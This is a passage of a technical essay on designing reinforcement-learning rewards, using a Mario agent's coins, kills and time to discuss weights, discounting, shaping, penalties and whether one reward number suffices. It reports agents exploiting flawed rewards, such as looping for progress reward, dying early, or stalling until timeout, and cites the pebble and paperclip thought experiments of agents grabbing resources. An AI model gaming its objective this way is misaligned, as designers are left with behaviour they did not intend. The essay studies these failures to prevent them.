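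The best agents also had a different memory design, so the weights explain only part of their advantage. A fairer comparison leaves out that design and changes only the source of the weights. On a simpler task with no opponents, agents that used the scoreboard's points as weights captured 14 flags per match, and agents with evolved weights captured 23. Adding the memory design to the second group raised this to 37.

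The evolved weights also changed during training. Early on, agents got a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled. The pickup reward shrank because experienced agents no longer needed encouragement to find the flag, not because picking it up had become less valuable. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) applied the same approach to simulated football, using match results to evolve both the reward weights and a separate discount factor for each reward.

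Capture the flag suits this approach because the rules already define a win. Mario's rules define finishing a level, but a designer who also cares about coins and kills needs a judge that counts them. The choice of judge decides which of the six runs the search would favour:

| Judge of success | Best run |
|---|---|
| Finishing the level | A, B, C, E and F tie |
| Time left at the flag | A |
| Finishing 700, time 1, coins 1.5, kills 4 | C |
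| Championship score | D |

If finishing the level is the only test, the search may choose a coin weight that helps lead Mario towards the flag, or give coins no weight at all. Neither result would show what a coin is worth to the designer. To test for both coins and time, the designer has to decide how much time a coin is worth, and so still makes the trade-off, but in the test instead of the reward.

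### Rewards written by language models

Language models have widened this kind of search because they can write new reward terms as well as change the weights. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's code without the reward, and GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards. The system trained an agent on each one and scored the agents with a fixed measure of success. It then gave GPT-4 the best reward, its score and a record of how each reward term had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 more. Each run had five rounds and each task had five runs, so the system tried up to 400 rewards per task.

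The record lets the model revise individual terms. If a term barely changes during training, the model can rescale, rewrite or drop it. In one example, where a robot hand had to rotate an object, a revised reward gave rotation a weight of 0.5 and closeness to the object 0.3, and subtracted 0.2 times a term for spinning speed. GPT-4 chose those weights, and whether they were kept depended on the measure of success.

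Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks. Its rewards beat those written by the tasks' designers on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The designers had tuned the training settings to suit their own rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka had an advantage too, because it chose among hundreds of rewards using the same measure that decided the final comparison.

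Later systems search more efficiently. Eureka builds each round on the best reward from the round before, so a bad round can lose a good design. In *R²E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the five best rewards found so far and use the language model to invent unusual rewards, to make the best one more stable, and to combine two good ones. They tested four systems with the same language model on six robot tasks. On their scale, 0 is the result of training with a reward only for success, and 1 is the result with the human-written reward.

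| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 |
| REvolve | 1.85 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 |
| R²E | 2.49 |

A single task accounts for most of R²E's lead. On the task of opening a cabinet with a robot arm, the human-written reward led to a score of 0.12 and R²E's led to 1.00, about eight times as much. Without that task, the averages would be 1.36 for R²E and 1.13 for Eureka. R²E still did best on each of the six tasks, but its typical gain over a human-written reward was closer to a third than to 150%.

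In all these tests, the measure of success was fixed before the search began. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the measure was forward speed, so a reward that produced a fast but ugly gait would count as good. The raters who called top-scoring humanoid policies unnatural were objecting to this kind of gap between score and quality of movement. If the championship score were the measure for Mario, improving the search would only make it better at finding runs like D.

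A search for a reward can also run until the results meet a target. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) describes a system that revises its reward until the network delivers a preset amount of useful data. Such a target works like a threshold and has the same advantages and drawbacks.

A language model can also do the judging. In *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024), the model writes a reward and ranks the robot's attempts. Where its ranking disagrees with the one the reward produces, the system adjusts the numbers in the reward. This improved training on tasks such as picking up a cube, where it is fairly obvious which attempt went better. Which of two game runs is better is a matter of taste, so the designer would have to describe theirs for a language model's ranking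 to reflect it.

People can also judge the agent's behaviour. Eureka can revise a reward in response to written comments, and REvolve's original version uses human feedback to rate behaviour with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Chang and colleagues object that such feedback is expensive. For Mario, a designer could limit the feedback needed by comparing a dozen runs once, fitting weights to those judgements and using the weights to score runs throughout the search. The search could then reward coins in whatever way trains the agent best, as long as the finished runs score well under the designer's weights.

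## Turning an episode score into a reward at every step

Weights that rank finished runs correctly can still train an agent badly. The score describes a whole run, but the agent learns from rewards at each step. The obvious way to convert a weighted sum is to reward each event when it happens. Under the championship weights, Mario would get 16 points on the step when he picks up a coin, 42 when he kills an enemy and 1024 when he touches the flag. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the run's score for those items.

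### Discounting changes the exchange rates

Most training algorithms discount each reward according to when it arrives. Suppose Mario can pick up a coin at step 20 and reach the flag at step 400. The table gives each reward's value at the start of the run.

| Discount factor | Finishing at step 400 | Coin at step 20 | Coins that equal finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1024 | 16 | 64 |
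| 0.999 | 686 | 15.7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 18.4 | 13.1 | 1.4 |

At 0.99, two early coins outweigh finishing the level. An agent that had to choose at the start would take the two coins and die rather than finish without them, although the designer set finishing at 64 coins. In general, if finishing has weight $w_f$ and arrives at step $t_f$, and a coin has weight $w_c$ and arrives at step $t_c$, the exchange rate is

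$\dfrac{w_f}{w_c}\,\gamma^{\,t_f - t_c}$.

As a rule of thumb, Peng and colleagues say that roughly the first $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps dominate a discounted return. That is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$. If every step gave the same reward, the first 100 steps would supply at least 63% of the return at $\gamma = 0.99$, however long the run lasted.

The distortion also changes as Mario moves through the level. Suppose a 20-step detour has one coin halfway, worth about 14.5 points when Mario sets out. The delay lowers the value of finishing by only 3.3 points if the flag is 400 steps away, so the detour is worthwhile, but by 153 points if the flag is 20 steps away, so it isn't. Without discounting or a weight on time, the detour would be worthwhile in both places.

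Discounting already rewards an agent for finishing sooner. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that designers add a reward of −1 per step to make an agent hurry, even though a discount factor below 1 indirectly has the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the flag 69 steps sooner doubles the discounted value of the finishing bonus. A designer who also gives time left a weight of 8 is rewarding speed twice.

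Raising the finishing weight is a poor fix. Making a finish at step 400 worth 64 early coins again would take a weight of about 46,700, which would make a finish at step 300 worth 175 early coins. Raising the discount factor is better, although the return then depends on many more later events and is harder to estimate. If every run is sure to end, the designer can drop discounting, as Peng and colleagues did in their experiments.

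The right discount factor also depends on the length of a step. If the agent switches from acting on every fourth frame to acting on every frame, 400 steps become 1,600, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the finishing bonus is worth only 0.0001 at the start. To keep the relative values of the rewards the same, the designer would have to raise the discount factor to about 0.9975.

### Rewards for progress

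Even with no discounting, an untrained agent learns very little from the finishing bonus, because it hardly ever reaches the flag. Designers therefore add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping.

A careless progress reward changes what the agent should do. Suppose Mario gets 1 point for every step to the right and nothing for a step to the left. The flag is 100 steps away and the run can last 400 steps. An agent that walks straight to the flag collects 100 points on the way. An agent that first spends 300 steps going back and forth collects 250 points and still reaches the flag. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded progress towards the goal, and the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly.

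Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which says how promising the state looks. For Mario it could be the distance from the start. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$.

Over a run of three steps, through states $s_0$ to $s_3$, the discounted extra rewards add up to

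$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$.

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the same cancellation for a run of $N$ steps, which leaves

shaped return = original return $+\ \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$.

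The agent can't influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because it has not acted yet, but it can influence $\Phi(s_N)$, the potential of the state where the run ends. If the designer sets that final potential to zero, shaping lowers the return of every run from the same start by the same amount. The ranking of policies, including which one is best, therefore stays the same, and the agent gains nothing overall by going back and forth between states.

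Grześ shows what can go wrong when the potential is not zero at the end of an episode. In his example, an agent chooses between an ending with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000 and an ending with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The last step gives $1000\gamma$ for the first ending and $100 + 10\gamma$ for the second, so the agent prefers the first, worse ending at any discount factor above about 0.10. Mario has the same problem because a run can end at the flag or in a pit. If the potential is distance, an agent that dies far to the right would keep its progress reward. The potential must therefore drop to zero at the flag, at death and, as Müller and Kudenko stress, when training stops a run after a fixed number of steps.

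The usual Mario reward is close to this form but not the same. The PyPI environment rewards the change in Mario's horizontal position, so moving left loses what moving right gains, and without discounting, walking back and forth gains nothing. But Mario keeps the accumulated distance reward when he dies, so distance becomes an objective of its own, as it was in the competition's rules. That is fine for a designer who thinks dying near the flag is better than dying at the start. A designer who wants distance only as a training aid should subtract the accumulated distance reward at the end of the episode.

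Potential-based shaping gives two failed runs with the same coins, kills and time the same undiscounted total, however far each one got. It therefore doesn't help a method that compares only the totals of whole runs, such as the genetic algorithm of Baldominos and colleagues. Shaping helps methods that estimate the value of each action from step to step. Müller and Kudenko cite a proof that in Q-learning, the standard method of this kind, shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the agent's initial estimates, which gives the agent a head start without changing the task.

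The head start can also mislead the agent for a while. Suppose the potential is Mario's distance from the start, the discount factor is 0.99, and he moves right by 3 units per step. The extra reward is positive only until he is 297 units from the start. At 2,000 units, each step to the right earns −17, because discounting takes more off the potential than the step adds. Standing still is worse, at −20, but an agent whose estimates start at zero lowers its estimate for walking right after trying it, then tries every other action before walking right again.

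Müller and Kudenko tested how much the initial value estimates matter on a 25 by 25 grid, where the agent had to walk between opposite corners. They used the best possible potential, which is each cell's true value under the best policy. With initial estimates of −1 or 1, the agent still had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. With 0 it learned fast but took long to settle, and with 0.01 it learned fast and settled sooner. Since initial estimates are hard to control in a neural network, they instead shift all the potentials, except those of final states, by the same constant. This adds a fixed amount to the shaping reward of every step that does not reach a final state.

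When the only reward was 1 for reaching the corner, the choice of shift determined whether the agent learned quickly or not at all. With a reward of −1 per step, results were mixed. The shift made the potentials very negative, so any ending, including running out of steps, brought a large positive reward. In some training runs, the agent got stuck heading for the cell where an earlier episode had been cut off. In theory those agents would have recovered given enough time, but a guarantee about the best policy doesn't limit how long an agent takes to find it.

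### Time penalties and early death

Designers often charge the agent for every unit of time so that it hurries. The agent can also stop the charges by dying.

Take a reward of 500 for the flag, −1 per unit of time and −25 for dying, with 200 units on the clock. If Mario tries to finish, he either succeeds after 100 units or dies after 50. With a chance $p$ of success, trying is worth

$400p - 75(1 - p) = 475p - 75$

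on average. Jumping straight into the first pit is worth −25. Trying is better only if $p$ is above 10.5%, and an untrained agent is well below that. It does best by dying at once, and an agent that dies at once gets no practice at finishing.

A larger death penalty helps less than one might expect, because Mario also receives it when he tries and fails. Raising it from 25 to 1000 lowers the required chance of success from 10.5% to 3.4%. The larger penalty can also lead the agent to stand still instead of killing itself. If running out of time doesn't count as a death, standing still until the clock stops loses only 200 points of reward, and trying is better only if the chance of success is above 59%.

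The better fix is to penalize Mario for the time left on the clock when he dies, and to treat running out of time as a death. Every failed run in this example then loses 225, no matter when or how it fails, so trying to finish is worthwhile at any chance of success above zero. The ranking of finished runs stays the same. This change would also have removed the points that Claessens's program earned for dying early under the championship rules.

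With MO-Gymnasium's Mario rewards, an agent usually scores better by staying alive than by dying early, because moving right earns more than the time penalty takes away. This changes when Mario is stuck. If he is in front of a pit he can't yet cross, with 150 units left on the clock, waiting until time runs out loses at least 150 points of reward, while jumping in loses 25.

The clearest experiments come from imitation learning, in which a second program rewards the agent for acting like an expert. Depending on the formula, these rewards are always positive, always negative or a mix of the two. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared the three types in small grid worlds. Agents given only positive rewards failed every task and always stayed until the time limit, because each extra step added to their total reward. Negative rewards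 worked best when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could also end in other ways, negative rewards led to shorter episodes but a lower success rate than mixed rewards.

Allowing both positive and negative rewards doesn't fully solve the problem. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that the second program easily recognises an untrained agent, so rewards early in training are mostly negative, and agents commonly learn to end the episode quickly instead of imitating the expert.

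These results make it risky to copy a fix from another task. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) trains a robot with a method that scales down the whole reward when the robot breaks a safety constraint. In the worst violations, the scaling also removes every penalty, which gives the robot a reason to break the constraint. The paper therefore makes every reward term zero or positive. That suits a robot that should keep going safely, but a Mario agent rewarded for every step it survives would have a reason to stay away from the flag.

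Penalties work best when combined with a reward for the result. In *RLVP* (2026), training on a penalty alone reduced task success to zero every time, while agents with no penalty kept making progress. A time penalty may not make an agent faster. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) added three sizes of time penalty to an existing method for finding a way through a maze. Episodes averaged 112 steps without a penalty, and 112, 111 and 119 steps with the small, medium and large penalties.

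### The average run and the average utility

When a policy can produce different runs, a ranking rule for single runs leaves a choice open. The designer can average the runs first and apply the utility function $u$ to the result, or apply $u$ to each run and average the utilities:

utility of the average run: $u(\mathbb{E}[v])$

average utility of the runs: $\mathbb{E}[u(v)]$

Researchers call the first scalarised expected return (SER) and the second expected scalarised return (ESR). The two are equal for a weighted sum but can be completely different for most other rules.

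A policy that produces run A or run B with equal probability dominates run F on average. Suppose the designer counts a run as a success if it finishes with at least 90 time units and at least 20 coins.

| Policy | Average time, coins, kills | Utility of the average run | Average utility of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always F | 95, 20, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B at random | 105, 22.5, 4 | 1 | 0 |

The random policy passes on average, but none of its runs pass, because A has too few coins and B too little time. The gap is smaller under gentler rules. Under the sum of square roots, F scores 17.22, while the random policy scores 17.99 if we average before applying the rule and 17.21 if we average after. Peng and colleagues note that for any rule with diminishing returns, averaging first gives a score at least as high, and that a policy can be the best by that measure while every run scores zero.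 Under a product, that happens if half the runs collect only coins and the other half only defeat enemies.

The right order depends on whether someone cares about each run or about the average over many runs. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, contrast a patient, who cares about the outcome of their own treatment, with a commuter, who can accept a few slow days if the drive is usually quick. Someone who wants every Mario run to look balanced is like the patient and should average the utilities. An entrant in a competition that adds up results over 40 levels is closer to the commuter. Requirements such as "finish at least 90% of levels" only make sense for averages, since a single run either finishes or doesn't.

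### Rewards that depend on what Mario already has

Under a weighted sum, a coin is worth the same whenever Mario finds it. If each additional coin is worth less, a coin in the same place can be worth fetching in one run but not in another, depending on how many coins Mario already has.

Suppose the score is again the sum of square roots, and Mario has 100 time units left when he sees a coin that takes 3 units to fetch. The lost time lowers his score by $\sqrt{100} - \sqrt{97} \approx 0.15$. If he has 5 coins, the next one adds $\sqrt{6} - \sqrt{5} \approx 0.21$, so he should fetch it. If he has 80, it adds only 0.06, so he should run on. An agent that doesn't know its coin count has to make the same choice in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them.

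*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which an agent's average score halves when it has no record of its earlier reward. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. The agent then chooses between the same two rewards, and its score, or utility, is the lower component of the two rewards' sum. With a record of the first reward, the agent can choose the other one and always score 4. Without that record, it chooses wrongly half the time and scores 0 in those runs, so it averages 2.

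The solution is to add the rewards collected so far to the agent's description of its situation, which researchers then call an augmented state. With the count available, the designer can also turn a curved score into step-by-step rewards. Each step pays the change in the score so far:

$r_t = u(v_{t+1}) - u(v_t)$,

where $v_t$ is the performance vector up to step $t$. Without discounting, the terms cancel as they did in shaping, and the total is the final score minus the starting score.

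Discounting spoils this approach if it also applies to the agent's running count, as it does in the standard definition. Suppose Mario collects a coin every 10 steps for 400 steps. He ends with 40 coins, but at a discount factor of 0.99 his discounted total is only 9.3, so he would fail a threshold of 20. Thresholds and square roots should therefore use the undiscounted count.

The count makes learning harder because, with up to 100 coins and 50 kills, each situation in the level splits into 5,151 versions. Peng and colleagues prove that the best policy may also depend on the number of steps left. They keep their calculation manageable by rounding the collected rewards down to a coarse grid. For Mario, that could mean counting coins in tens.

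Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent trained on an augmented state still needs its rewards, or a substitute for them, after training, because its policy depends on the running total. Earlier work had missed this. Rewards are usually easy to supply in a video game, since the agent plays in the same program that trained it, but the kill counter that the Mario designer had to add for scoring must stay in place whenever the agent plays. Supplying them is harder for robots, because the thermal cameras or motion-capture sensors that measured the reward in the laboratory may be missing where the robot works.

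One substitute is a model that predicts the rewards, but the agent should train with it from the start. In the example above, such a model would predict the first reward as (2, 2), the average of the two possibilities. The agent would then have to guess at the second step and would average 2. If a path that always gives (3, 3) were also available, this agent should take it, while an agent that saw its true rewards should not. The running total is unnecessary if nothing in the environment is random or if rewards come only at the end, because the total is then the same every time the agent reaches a given state.

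### When good decisions at each step miss the best policy

A running total isn't enough when the environment is random and the designer judges a policy by its average results. Ding and colleagues studied this in Space Traders, a task with only two decisions, in which a ship delivers goods to another planet and returns with the payment. For each leg, the ship can take a safe but slow indirect route, go directly with a 90% chance of success, or teleport in no time with an 85% chance. The designer wants the fastest policy that succeeds in at least 88% of trips. The table shows five of the nine fixed policies, with averages from Ding and colleagues.

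| Outward leg | Return leg | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.6 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 |

The best policy is to take the direct route out and the indirect route back. Ding and colleagues trained agents with a multi-objective version of Q-learning, which estimates the reward vector each action will lead to and picks the action whose estimate ranks highest. Of 20 training runs, 1 ended with the best policy. Most ended with the indirect route out and the direct route back, which has the same success rate but takes 5.4 units longer.

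The agent makes its mistake on the second planet. It takes the direct route home because that route is faster than the indirect one and succeeds 90% of the time, above the required 88%. But that 90% excludes trips lost on the outward leg, which count towards the 88%. Once the agent is committed to the direct route home, only the safe outward route keeps the overall success rate above 88%. A Mario agent required to finish 88% of its runs would make the same mistake in a level with two risky jumps if it judged the second jump without counting the runs that ended at the first.

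Random luck during training is a second problem, because a few successes in a row can push an estimate over the threshold and make the agent switch to a policy that actually falls short. A small error in an estimate can reduce utility by any amount with a threshold, but only by a small amount under a weighted sum. When the team let the learning updates shrink to zero, the switching stopped, but all 20 runs settled on the same wrong policy.

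Ding and colleagues tried three repairs, all with shrinking updates:

| Repair | Original task | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Give −1 for a failed trip | Best policy in 20 of 20 runs | One extra state on the direct route brings back the wrong policy |
| Track average results over all trips | Best policy in 20 of 20 runs | Misses the best policy when the team changes the time costs |
| Choose a complete policy before each trip | Best policy in nearly every run | Far too many policies in larger tasks |

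The penalty for failure worked because it let the agent tell how much risk it had already taken. After the direct outward leg, the agent's expected total for success was −0.1 instead of 0. This signal depended on the layout of this one task. Choosing complete policies in advance removes the cause of the problem, but with the seven actions of Yang and colleagues' Mario agent and only 20 situations, there would already be about $8 \times 10^{16}$ policies to compare.

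A designer who accepts random policies can do better than any fixed policy in the table. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mixes two of them, teleporting out and returning indirectly on 65% of trips and taking the indirect route both ways on the rest. By our calculation, this mixture succeeds 90.25% of the time and takes 13.2 units on average, so it dominates the best fixed policy, just as the mixture of A and B dominates F. The paper adds that behaviour that varies this much from trip to trip won't suit every task.

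All of this applies only when the environment is random, the rule is not a weighted sum, and the designer judges the average run. Space Traders is also tiny, so it can show that a method fails but not how often it would fail in a real game. For larger tasks, Ding and colleagues recommend exploring methods that adjust the whole policy at once instead of estimating each action separately, though they did not test any. Roy and colleagues' constraint method is one candidate for Mario because it lets the designer set a required finishing rate directly.

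## Which preferences a single reward number cannot express

A designer who sets a required finishing rate no longer relies on one fixed reward. Most reinforcement learning relies on the assumption that a single reward is always enough. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, called this the reward hypothesis and stated it as the claim that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. Mario's coins, kills and time can show where the hypothesis holds and where it fails.

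### The argument over one number

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose a separate hypothesis about what a single reward can teach. They argue that an agent that maximises almost any reward in a rich environment will need perception, memory, planning and social skills, and will acquire them along the way. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals.

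The best evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every earlier step. It learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence, as a good player must, without a separate reward for either. Designers of earlier programs set a separate goal for each skill and struggled to combine the goals.

Silver and colleagues also expect a single reward to handle several objectives, because it can represent weighted combinations of them, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They treat multi-objective learning as a special case, which they think a general method would also solve. They add that methods built for a special case usually don't generalise.

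*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues the reverse, that the reward vector is the general case because a single reward is a vector with one entry. Weighted combinations miss solutions such as run F, and some strict priorities have no numerical representation.

Vamplew and colleagues also object on grounds of safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects, and that might invent new technology or build a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI uses up all available resources to make paperclips. An agent with separate objectives for safety and ethics could weigh these against collecting pebbles, and could report which trade-off it had made.

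Animals provide some evidence for both sides. Evolution selects only for reproductive success, yet it has produced animals with separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with one overall reward might likewise develop several objectives. But the agent would have to change its own internal structure to do so, and they think building the objectives in from the start is more practical.

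The two papers are mostly about different questions. AlphaZero is good evidence that one reward can teach many skills, but the rules of Go define winning, whereas a Mario designer has to decide what should count as winning. Using a reward vector doesn't remove that decision, because the designer still needs a rule for choosing between runs. If the rule gives every run a number, the environment can give the agent that number as a single reward when the run ends. With the Chebyshev rule that put F first, this reward would favour F, so run F is a counterexample to weighted sums but not to single rewards. Silver and colleagues' formal model allows such a reward because it lets the reward depend on everything that has happened so far.

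### Five conditions for a single reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) establishes exactly when that hypothesis holds. It starts from a person's preferences between uncertain outcomes, such as "run A for certain" or "run B or run D with equal probability". It proves that a reward calculated from the current step alone, called a Markov reward, can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory.

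| Condition | In plain words | A Mario preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Neither B nor C is better, and one more coin for B changes nothing |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | F beats A, B beats F, and A beats B |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third leaves their order unchanged | The most coins on average, provided 90% of runs finish |
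| Continuity | Some mixture of the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one | No number of coins justifies any extra risk of not finishing |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two continuations may weaken a preference between them but never reverses it | Take the upper route only after taking the lower one |

A single reward can exactly express any preference that meets the first four conditions, provided the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward at each step is then the change in the utility of the run so far, as it was for curved scores. If the preference also meets the fifth condition, the reward needs no record of the past, although the discount factor may have to vary from step to step. A preference that breaks only the fifth condition therefore requires the agent to remember some of the run. No single reward can exactly express a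 preference that breaks any of the first four, however much the agent remembers.

Transitivity is the least controversial requirement. A single reward number cannot represent cyclic preferences like those in the table, which came from the earlier time tolerance. Few designers would defend that cycle as their goal, and most would fix the rule instead.

### Runs that are neither better nor equal

Completeness is harder to dismiss. Suppose a designer compares run B (60 time units, 40 coins, 6 kills) with run C (90 time units, 12 coins, 20 kills) and ranks neither higher. The two may be equally good. Philosophers would check this with the small-improvement test, which here means adding one coin to B. The improved run is better than B, so if B and C were equally good, it would also have to be better than C. If the designer still ranks neither the improved run nor C higher, B and C were not equally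 good.

A single reward number can't express this. If a kill is worth 4 time units and a coin about 3.07, B and C tie, and one more coin for B puts it ahead by about 3.07.

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls the relation that the test detects being "on a par". *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes her view that two options can be on a par when their values are similar but have no precise exchange rate. On this view B and C are comparable, by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, while others would call them incomparable. A single reward number cannot express the relation on either view, because one number can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another.

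Some cases disappear when the designer asks a more specific question. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes Chang's remark that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length. A designer who can't say whether B or C is the better run may find it easy to say which is more fun to watch.

A simpler explanation is that the designer is only uncertain. They may have an exact exchange rate without knowing what it is, just as someone can be unsure which of two similar suitcases is heavier. Wang calls this a minority view among philosophers and rejects it, but gives no argument against it. One reason to side with Wang is that the designer already knows every fact about both runs, so any remaining uncertainty would have to be about their own values.

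However, the small-improvement test is weaker in practice than in theory. In the Bradley–Terry model, suppose B and C have equal totals, a coin is worth 3 time units and $s$ is 20. Adding a coin to B raises the chance that the designer chooses it only from 50% to 53.7%. Detecting that change would take several hundred answers, so a designer who shows no clear preference after the coin is added may still have an exact exchange rate.

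Even if the preferences really are incomplete, the designer can still train an agent. Bowling and colleagues point to the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 developed a utility theory without completeness. In his theory, a preferred option always gets a higher number, but one option can also get a higher number than another when there is no preference between them. A reward of this kind might put C above B although the designer has no such preference, but it would never put D above A, because the designer is sure that A is better. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore never pick an option when the designer prefers another available one.

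### Wang's two problems

Wang argues that incomplete preferences cause two wider problems for AI agents. The first, the Identification Problem, is that an agent that optimises can't recognise incomparable pairs like B and C, which Wang calls "incommensurable". A weighted sum always returns a winner or a tie. A Pareto set leaves too many pairs unranked, since it keeps B and C but also A and D, which the designer can easily choose between. Similar probabilities for two actions don't identify an incomparable pair either, because the agent may assign them when it is uncertain or when the actions are equally good.

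According to Wang, this causes three problems. Methods that need one correct set of weights get stuck when there isn't one. People may distrust an agent that never finds any choice hard. Records of human choices also become misleading, since someone who picked B may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after some thought.

The point about records is the most convincing. It applies directly to learning weights from comparisons, where the usual model treats all three cases as evidence that B is worth more. The point about distrust is weaker because, as Wang concedes, people have long let ordinary computer programs make choices for them without expecting the programs to detect hard ones.

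As a remedy, Wang proposes giving the agent several reward functions with slightly different weights and letting it prefer one option only if all of them agree. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. For B and C, the designer might allow a coin to be worth 2, 3 or 4 time units and fix a kill at 4. The totals below omit the finishing weight, which is the same for both runs.

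| Value of a coin | B | C | B with one more coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 164 | 194 | 166 |
| 3 | 204 | 206 | 207 |
| 4 | 244 | 218 | 248 |

The three functions rank B and C differently, and they still do after B gets one more coin, so the agent passes the small-improvement test. B needs 16 more coins before all three rank it above C.

Wang has not tested this proposal. One practical weakness is that a designer who couldn't name one exchange rate must now name the exact ends of a range. If the lowest allowed value of a coin were 2.5 instead of 2, B would need 7 more coins rather than 16. The same set of functions would also suit a designer who has one exact rate but doesn't know it. Wang insists that the two cases differ because only the second has a correct rate, but the agent would make the same decisions in both.

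The remedy also undercuts some of Wang's broader claims. Each function in the set is an ordinary reward, so the problem comes from using only one, not from optimisation itself. Wang's claim that all current AI agents have this problem depends on excluding language models, on the grounds that they imitate a decision-maker rather than weigh objectives of their own. Wang applies this reasoning even to language models that act directly, which is open to dispute.

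Wang's second problem, the Resolution Problem, is what an agent should do once it has found a hard choice. People can sometimes resolve one by reconsidering their priorities until they prefer one option. Wang takes it as a fact that no existing agent can change its own objectives in this way, since even self-modifying systems follow rules people designed. Wang also doubts that anyone should want such an agent, because it might adopt objectives that people don't share.

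The remaining options are to ask a person or choose at random. Chang recommends that the machine stop and wait for human input. Wang replies that this would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car, which may face many hard choices on one journey. The Mario agent's designer has more time and can review the disputed pairs before training starts. If B and C are still disputed after that, a random choice does no harm. Wang also sees no harm in choosing at random between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, but doesn't extend this to choices that would change someone's life.

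### Requirements on averages

A required finishing rate violates independence. Suppose the rule is to maximize the average number of coins, provided that at least 90% of runs finish. Policy P finishes 80% of its runs and averages 60 coins, while policy Q finishes 90% and averages 20. Q is better because P misses the requirement.

The order of P and Q reverses if, in a random half of its runs, the agent instead plays a third policy that always finishes and collects 10 coins. Mixed with this policy, P finishes 90% of its runs and averages 35 coins, while Q finishes 95% and averages 15. Both now meet the requirement, so P is better. A single reward can't produce this reversal, because mixing in the third policy halves the difference between the average rewards of P and Q without changing its sign. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to argue against constraints in general.

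In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a broader result about rules that rank policies by their expected return on each objective. If a Markov reward ranks all the policies in the same order as such a rule, then some weighted sum of the objectives does too. A Markov reward therefore cannot express a ranking by strict priority, the lowest score, the number of thresholds met or a constraint on one objective, except in trivial cases such as a constraint that every policy satisfies. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining the preferences of several people into those of a group.

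A single reward cannot express the lowest-score rule, which ranks policies by the lowest of their average scores. Suppose one policy averages 10 coins and no kills, and another averages no coins and 10 kills. Both have a lowest score of 0. An agent that plays each policy half the time averages 5 coins and 5 kills, so its lowest score is 5 and it ranks first under the rule. But under a single reward, its expected total is halfway between the totals of the two policies, so it can't beat both.

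This objection applies only to rules that use averages as their inputs. If the designer scores each run separately and then averages the scores, independence holds automatically.

### Strict priority

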